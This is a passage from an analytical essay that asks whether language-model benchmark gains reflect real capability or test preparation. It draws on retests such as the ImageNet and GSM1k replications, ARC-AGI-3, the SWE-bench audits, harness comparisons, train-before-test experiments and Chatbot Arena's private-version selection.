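Both games assume that models have a correct order for the scores to recover. In the leaderboard game, capability is a single number. Chen and colleagues note that it could instead be a weighted combination of several abilities, with weights that depend on the benchmark. A coding benchmark and a medical benchmark could then rank the same models differently and both be correct, because they draw on different abilities. In the game with private tasks, society's weights combine all tasks into one number. If one model is better at coding and another at medicine, someone has to choose the weights before either can count as more capable. How much this matters depends on how well a single dimension explains performance across benchmarks, which is an empirical question.

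Even a perfect ranking of models does not determine the carry-over ratio. If every model's capability rises by 3 points in a year and extra preparation adds another 7 points to every score, the order stays correct, but the ratio is only 0.3.

Tuning every model by the same amount each year would remove this source of error if developers then did no preparation of their own. Any score gain would come entirely from capability. But equal score gains could still reflect unequal gains in capability, because the theory requires only that v(θ, e) rises with θ, not that equal increases in θ add equal numbers of points.

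The selection formula requires the share of score variance that comes from capability, which cannot be calculated from the scores alone. If the scores on a benchmark have a variance of 18, capability could account for 17 and preparation for 1, or each could account for 9. A model that scores 10 points above average would have an expected capability 9.4 points above average in the first case and 5 in the second. Telling the cases apart requires a second measurement of the same models that depends less on preparation and just as much on capability.

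## Retesting with new or changed questions

The simplest second measurement is a new test for the same models. Researchers can write new questions in the same way as the old ones, or they can change the structure of the task as well. Suppose a benchmark score has risen by 10, with 3 points from general capability, 5 from practice on similar questions and 2 from memorised answers. If all the tests are equally hard, the gains look like this:

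| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| Original questions | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 |
| New questions of the same kind | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Questions with a different structure | 3 |

Memorised answers don't help with new questions, and practice on the old test doesn't help if the structure changes too. But new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, and if they are harder, scores fall even for a model that never saw the old test. Researchers therefore retest many models and compare their ranking as well as their scores. Harder questions should lower every score but leave the ranking mostly intact, whereas the ranking should change if some models memorised more of the old test than others.

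### Rebuilding ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and often tuned their models directly on the test images. For the new ImageNet set, the team took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students replaced the original student labellers, and the team kept 2,000 images.

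Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, came 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

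drop = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy on the new images, because a sample of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of differences between the old and new images, "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared older and newer models. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so adaptation should have made their gains smaller on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

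Part of that surplus comes from the percentage scale. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network scored 88.5% on the old test and 77.5% on the new one, while the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The best model's lead was therefore 9.9 points on the old test and 18.0 on the new one, but its old score could hardly have been higher. Recht and colleagues found that their data fit a straight line better on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve. On that scale the two gains are equal. On the log-odds scale, the new gain is 0.87 times the old one. Whether gains were larger on the new images depends on the scale, but on all three scales most of the progress carried over to the new test.

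The difficulty of the new images depended on small choices in how they were selected. The team recorded how often workers agreed that an image matched its label, and built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. When they matched the agreement rates of the original images, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they required at least 70% agreement, it fell by 3.2 points, and when they took the images with the highest agreement, it rose by 2.1.

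*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching had made the new test harder. The first team had estimated agreement from about ten workers per image, so some unclear photographs got high agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this error, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

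Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out adaptation that raised every model's score by the same amount, which would inflate the scores but not the gains from one model to the next. Koyejo thinks the result proves that a ranking can hold on a new test, but not that it always will.

### Rebuilding a school maths test

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because their training data may contain the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore created GSM1k, a new version of the word-problem benchmark GSM8K. Human annotators each saw three of the original problems and wrote new ones with the same estimated number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the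 team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final step that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

The two sets seem to be about equally hard. When 19 annotators tried to pick the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new problems may be slightly easier.

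The models with the largest drops nevertheless scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, but this likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). Even models with large drops had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

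Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems. It seems unlikely that Mistral took special care with just one model, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

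If they are right, a score that doesn't drop is only weak evidence that the training data were clean. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points by memorising the old ones. By June 2024, the best models' reported scores on GSM8K were already above 95%, so retests this difficult can reveal little about their successors. On harder tests, where models fail many questions, memorised answers can raise scores much more.

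A drop on GSM1k is also more informative for some models than for others. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only once someone has validated it for that system, because developers optimise their systems differently. GSM8K overstated the ability of the smaller Mistral models but not of Mistral Large. Because GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K, training a model on thousands of similar word problems would have raised both scores without causing a drop.

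### Paraphrases and successors

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Paul predicts that models will keep their ranking on variants of a test that preserve the structure of its questions. Scores should collapse on variants that change that structure.

For the first half of the prediction, Paul reports results on 264,761 paraphrased questions. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, stayed above 0.9 within each group of models, so more than 95% of model pairs kept their order, leaving ties aside. But paraphrasing is a mild change, and a model that has memorised a question and its answer may still answer correctly when the question is reworded. A stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that the models haven't seen the test.

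Paraphrases can still reveal differences between models with the same original score. Paul finds two models that both score 100% but differ about fortyfold in their sensitivity to rewording. That seems to be an exception, since *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that models usually become more consistent on a task as they get better at it.

Paul compares benchmarks with their successors. Scores fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, where the ranking stayed the same. These are retests only if both scores in each pair come from the same model and harness, and Paul identifies neither in the abstract.

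A different choice of model would have produced nearly the same drop from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3. The 0.37% looks like the result of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists at 0.40%, and none of the four leading models in that list scored above 0.50%. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, and the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. This was the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

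The scoring also changed, which makes the drop look larger. ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline for each level by the model's action count and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. Testers stop a model after five times the human number, so it could complete every level and still score only about 4%. But the scoring can't explain the whole drop. Each completed level earns at least 4%, so a total of 0.37% means the model completed less than a tenth of the levels, with later levels counting for more.

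The pair of coding scores is much less clear. A co-creator of SWE-bench, writing on Hacker News, attributes the 93.9% to the AI company Anthropic, but the 77.8% may come from a different model or from the same model run with different software. The 16-point difference is small enough that a change in software might explain most of it. SWE-bench Pro also has longer tasks in more programming languages, so some drop would be natural even if the model had not adapted to the earlier benchmark.

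### The recovery on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize believes that developers' models had adapted to its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. The official test puzzles were private but very similar to the public ones. A developer could have a model generate and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of what the private test could contain. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model knew ARC data well, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

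Progress on the new games was fast, although one might have expected it to be slow if scores on the older puzzles had come mostly from practice. The best score rose from 0.50% when the games were released in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's result. Both scores were measured on private games with a minimal harness. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

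There are good reasons to think part of this rise reflects general learning. The 25 public games share few of their mechanics with the private ones, so a model can't do well on the private games just by remembering the public ones. While playing, Astra used its own shorthand to note where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a harness that also preserved its private reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers Astra a marked step up in capability but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

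The same evidence fits a model that had practised on thousands of games built to resemble ARC-AGI-3. It would also write efficient notes and need few actions, even if it had never seen a private game. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but an outside tester can't tell from a model's answers which games its developer trained it on.

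Results on other tests are mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra and the model it replaced both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks and gave fewer false answers, but did worse on several other tests, including one of scientific programming. The equal index scores make it harder to believe that general capability rose as steeply as the ARC-AGI-3 score. They don't show that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was narrow, because an average can hide a large gain in one ability.

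The speed of the recovery can't show whether it came from general progress or targeted training, because both can be fast. It would help more if a developer trained one version of a model with ARC-like games and another without them, then compared their scores. An independent group could also write interactive puzzles in a very different format, without announcing them, and run Sol and Astra on them in the same harness. If Astra's lead on those puzzles were about as large as on ARC-AGI-3, after adjusting for difficulty, general learning would be the better explanation, whereas practice would be more likely if the lead mostly disappeared.

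### The two SWE-bench audits

In each task of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, a model receives a description of a real fault in an open-source program and must write a fix. The score depends on hidden tests that the program's developers wrote to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks as a more reliable measure, selected after engineers had reviewed 1,699.

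In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

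Such faults make scores understate capability. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 84%. If a model improved from solving 80% of the sound tasks to 95%, its score would rise from 67% to 79%, a gain of about 12 points instead of 15. A slowdown near the top of this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that coding ability has stopped improving.

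Faulty tests give an advantage to models that remember the original fix from their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the program had introduced it. The later score of 93.9% corresponds to about 470 solved tasks, but the audit found 82 tasks faulty, which leaves only 418 others. The model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks, from memory or by guessing what the tests required.

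To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. The tests showed that frontier models could reproduce some of the fixes and task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of its fix and description. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used a separate model to check that its questions had not revealed too much.

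OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, but its evidence does not fully support this. The audit shows that the models had seen some tasks and that this helped on some of them, but it does not estimate how much exposure contributed to the score gains from one model to the next. OpenAI may also have had an interest in the conclusion, because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out, a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are.

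SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on it. OpenAI audited the benchmark after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, AI agents and a researcher counted 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, a figure between the two counts.

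Faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower scores. As before, some tests reject correct fixes. Others check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found such lax tests in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if it passed all 69 with lax tests, at least 36 passes came from tasks with other faults, where a model has to guess or remember what the tests require.

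None of this shows that the rise of 57 points was mostly an illusion. About a third of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so even if the best model passed all of them, it must have solved at least 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. At the start of the eight months, a model scoring 23.3% had solved at most 170 tasks, equal to 35% of the sound ones. The score on sound tasks must therefore have at least roughly doubled. These figures don't establish whether the models got better at programming in general or at this kind of task, or how much memorisation contributed. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own scores on SWE-bench Pro.

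Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without saying which tasks were broken. With that list, anyone could recalculate old and new models' scores on only the valid tasks and see how much of the rise remains.

### The harness as part of the score

A retest also has to hold the harness fixed. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all models alike: after each action, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort were:

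| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. As TNW points out in a correction of its own coverage, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 55 points came from the change of model and 37 from the change of harness. OpenAI had already shown that the same features could help Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from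 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

A gain from a better harness need not be adaptation to the test. OpenAI argues that its products use these two settings, so scores without them understate what customers get. That seems reasonable for a buyer who will use the model in those products, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. By contrast, with one harness written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The two kinds of harness differ in whether the improvement extends to tasks that their makers did not have in mind, and the same question applies to training.

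Harnesses have a large effect on coding scores too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch finds that weaker models are especially sensitive to the harness, so changing it may also alter the ranking. Epoch's page on SWE-bench Verified records that the scores of existing models rose significantly when Epoch improved its own harness in February 2026. Plotting old and new results on one chart would make this rise look like progress in the models, so Epoch shows only results from the new version by default.

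The company that hosts a model can affect its score. Epoch ran several openly available models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% with some hosts and less than 40% with others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers for this experiment. Hosting problems like these could also cause a lower score on a retest.

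### More questions of the same kind

A retest that uses the same models, the same harness and equally difficult questions is a good way to detect memorised answers. Changing the structure of the questions can also reveal skills that work only in one format. But passing shows only that a model's ability extends to the new questions, which usually have a lot in common with the old ones.

GSM1k's problems, like GSM8K's, state everything the solver needs and have a positive whole number as the answer. A model that does equally well on both may still fail when a real problem leaves out a number or includes an irrelevant one. SWE-bench Pro changed the programming languages and task length but still used hidden tests to determine success. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) finds that software maintainers would reject many fixes that pass such tests.

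ARC-AGI-3 differs from its predecessor much more than either of these does, but it is also made up of closed puzzles. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, where goals are often open-ended.

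## Experiments that equalise or vary test preparation

Retesting a model with similar questions can't show how much it has practised that type of task. Outsiders usually can't check the training data either, because developers rarely publish it. Experimenters can address this problem by doing some of the training themselves.

Suppose an older model scores 60 on a benchmark and a newer one scores 70. Experimenters can equalise preparation by training both models on test-like material until more of it no longer helps, then testing them again. The newer model's lead should disappear if it came from better preparation by the developer, and remain if it came from greater capability. Experimenters can also vary preparation by training copies of one model on different amounts of test-like material and checking whether scores on unrelated tests change too.

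### Equal training for old and new models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) equalised the test preparation of 56 open base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that time, developers began to report mixing question-and-answer material into initial training, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

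Models trained with more computation tend to score higher, so a fair comparison has to hold computation fixed. The team fitted the equation

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N,

where C is the computation that went into a model's initial training, c marks the point below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' average lead at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

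The team then trained every model on the same extra material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 maths problems before the GSM8K test. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already seen plenty of similar material.

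The same training could also create a lead. When the team trained copies of the larger old models on this material, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the team trained both groups further, the difference disappeared again.

Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the extra training, so the whole rise in scores was not an illusion. But the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation mostly disappeared. There was still some practical progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but is almost nine times as large and so costs much more to run.

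### Format or skill

Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come mostly from its multiple-choice format, in which the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the "cloze" format, the prompt leaves out the list, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point with cloze scoring. They also made the opposite change to HellaSwag and to ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark unrelated to ARC-AGI. Newer and older models scored about the same in the usual cloze format, but newer ones led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions became multiple choice. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain a lead that depends so much on format.

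The content of the extra training supports this interpretation. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that the multiple-choice training material is largely reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. The older models are therefore very unlikely to have learned the missing facts from that material.

The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model maths. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead was a real ability that the older models then acquired too. The experiment shows that the lead was easy to reproduce, but not whether it was useful outside the test. Finding that out requires training a model on maths and testing it on something else.

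The team estimated that newer models had an advantage of 0.0 points on GSM8K after accounting for test preparation, with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are also compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points. The analysis assumes that the extra training brought every model to the point where more practice would not help, and that practice added at the end works like practice mixed into the initial training.

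### Sudden new abilities

Extra training also changed the evidence for emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Before the extra training, the older models beat chance on MMLU only when their initial training had used at least about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. Accuracy also rose more steadily with computation, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

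MMLU scores may jump as models get larger because smaller models know many of the answers but cannot work with a list of options. They score about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing, until larger models learn the format and their scores reflect what they know. Earlier researchers attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and recommended the Brier score, which takes the model's confidence in each option into account. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU persisted with the Brier score, but that cloze scoring, which does not require the model to choose from a list, gave a smoother curve even with plain accuracy. A sudden rise on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of an equally sudden rise in general capability.

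### Rankings after equal training

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, equalising it should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks on subjects from grammar to medicine. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the benchmark's practice set and then ranked the trained models on its test questions. This produced 1,464 trained models in all.

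After the training, average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks now ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55, no better than the earlier agreement between maths and commonsense reasoning (0.64), to 0.84. A single dimension accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

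The models' ranking after the extra training seems to reflect something they already had, which suggests that the training did not create this agreement by making them more alike. The team measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Base models that predicted the text better before the extra training tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78). The relationship was weaker for models that their developers had trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51).

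The choice of models and benchmarks probably contributed to this result, though. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the single dimension rose with the computation used in initial training. Part of the agreement between benchmarks may reflect only that big models beat small ones, which would not help much in choosing between two leading models of similar size. The team also dropped six benchmarks where training had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

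Each model had practised for every test, so this agreement shows that a model that does well after practice on one task also tends to do well after practice on another. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own task. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would do on a task nobody has trained it for.

### Training on Arena data

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions to practise. Visitors type in whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on past Arena conversations raises performance on this leaderboard and elsewhere. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

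One experiment trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena data. The rest of the training data covered instructions, languages, maths and code. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copies were also tested on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark.

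| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena. The experiment shows that Arena data can raise Arena-style scores without raising general knowledge, but MMLU is a poor test of whether the model got better at conversation. A model that learned to write clearer and more helpful answers would also improve on ArenaHard and gain little on a multiple-choice exam. An open-ended test with different users and a different judge would have been more informative.

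Some of the benefit may come from visitors often asking the same questions. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Access to past questions was also very uneven. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. The paper does not establish which companies trained on the data, but those with the most data could prepare more than the rest.

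### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers could also raise their Arena scores without any training. The leaderboard let some of them privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

The best of several scores is too high on average even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some random error. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

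LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that noise. The margins of about ±20 points imply a standard deviation of roughly 10, so the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. The gain would be larger if the versions really differed, but the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* don't settle how much larger. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

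LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows and that larger developers build more models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators defended private testing as a way to find the version that people like best. Choosing that version improves the product if Arena voters want the same things as other users, but Singh and colleagues doubt that they do. Arena limits the length of questions, and its visitors include many software developers, who seem to like puzzles more than most people do.

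The operators have since published more detailed rules. LMArena (2025) announced that, from September of that year, a public log would record all changes to the leaderboard's methods. Under its April 2026 policy, the leaderboard, now called Arena, marks a score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. The operators also state that once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it and the score will appear.

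Fresh votes are a good remedy for lucky scores, because a version that was lucky before its release is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. They don't correct for choosing a version that suits Arena's visitors better than it suits other people. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of all their scores.

### Training on maths and testing elsewhere

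The GSM8K result left open whether maths practice makes a model better at other things. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in maths had not improved correspondingly on other tasks. Training method was a better predictor of whether gains carried over than model size or family, but finished models differ in many ways at once, so the team also ran an experiment.

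They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model on the same maths problems with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in each group. The imitation column shows scores for the copy trained on solutions with long written-out reasoning.

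| | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both methods raised maths scores by more than 20 points. After reinforcement learning, the model also improved in the other groups, but after imitation it lost more than half of its score on conversation, instructions and common sense. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from its own solutions. They found that the model's internal representations and choice of words shifted less after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

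The third row of the table is a reason for caution about the size of the transfer. Scores on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 69 however the team trained the model. This was true even of a second imitation copy, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, although its maths average rose by less than 5 points. It seems unlikely that training which improved maths so little taught the model to plan. More probably, the base model had failed to answer in the expected form and any training in answering questions fixed that. With ACPBench excluded, imitation brought almost no gain in other reasoning, while reinforcement learning still brought almost 10 points.

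Answer format may also exaggerate the losses. On HaluEval, a test of recognising invented facts, the imitation copy fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should score far higher than that, so many of the copy's answers were probably in a form the grader didn't accept. Answers in the wrong form would still annoy a user, but they are a different problem from lost knowledge.

Wang and Heckel tested whether reinforcement learning and similar methods improve even mathematical reasoning as much as scores suggest. They compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. At the 7-billion-parameter size, these versions' published scores averaged 27 points above the base model's. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same additional reinforcement learning, first on a single problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's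 own questions without the answer key. In the second stage, they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Afterwards, the average gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the specialised versions.

Wang and Heckel trained models on test questions without showing them the correct answers, which reduces the concern about contamination. Models trained on half of one benchmark scored nearly the same on that half as on the half they had not seen. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than from better reasoning.

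That may be too strong, because the base model had by then received much the same kind of maths training as the specialised versions. It reached their level with little extra training, so they had probably not acquired a deep new ability. The specialised versions still solved more problems than the base model did before that training, which is what matters to someone who uses a model without training it further.

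Versions that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. Wang and Heckel compared these versions only on maths benchmarks, so the result is compatible with Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation transfers badly. A model can become genuinely better at maths by imitation and worse at conversation. It would be useful to give Huan and colleagues' models Wang and Heckel's equal training for the tests outside maths. If the advantage of reinforcement learning remained, it could not be due only to the base model's difficulty with the format.

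### Objections to tuning first

Zhang and colleagues take tuned scores to measure a model's "potential", but they recommend reporting untuned scores as well because most users receive a model untuned. The difference between the two scores matters most when preparation is also useful outside the test. Skill at multiple-choice questions is of little use to most customers, but a model that reliably understands instructions is much more useful to them than one that could learn to. If equal tuning removes that advantage, the comparison leaves out a real improvement along with the test-specific one. A forecast of what next year's released models will do at work should therefore not rely on tuned scores alone.

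The outcome also depends on the tuning material. Wang and Heckel trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the same benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. An evaluator could favour one developer by choosing material close to what another developer's models had already seen. Wang and Heckel's method avoids this choice and needs only one solved example, but it still requires access to the model's training.

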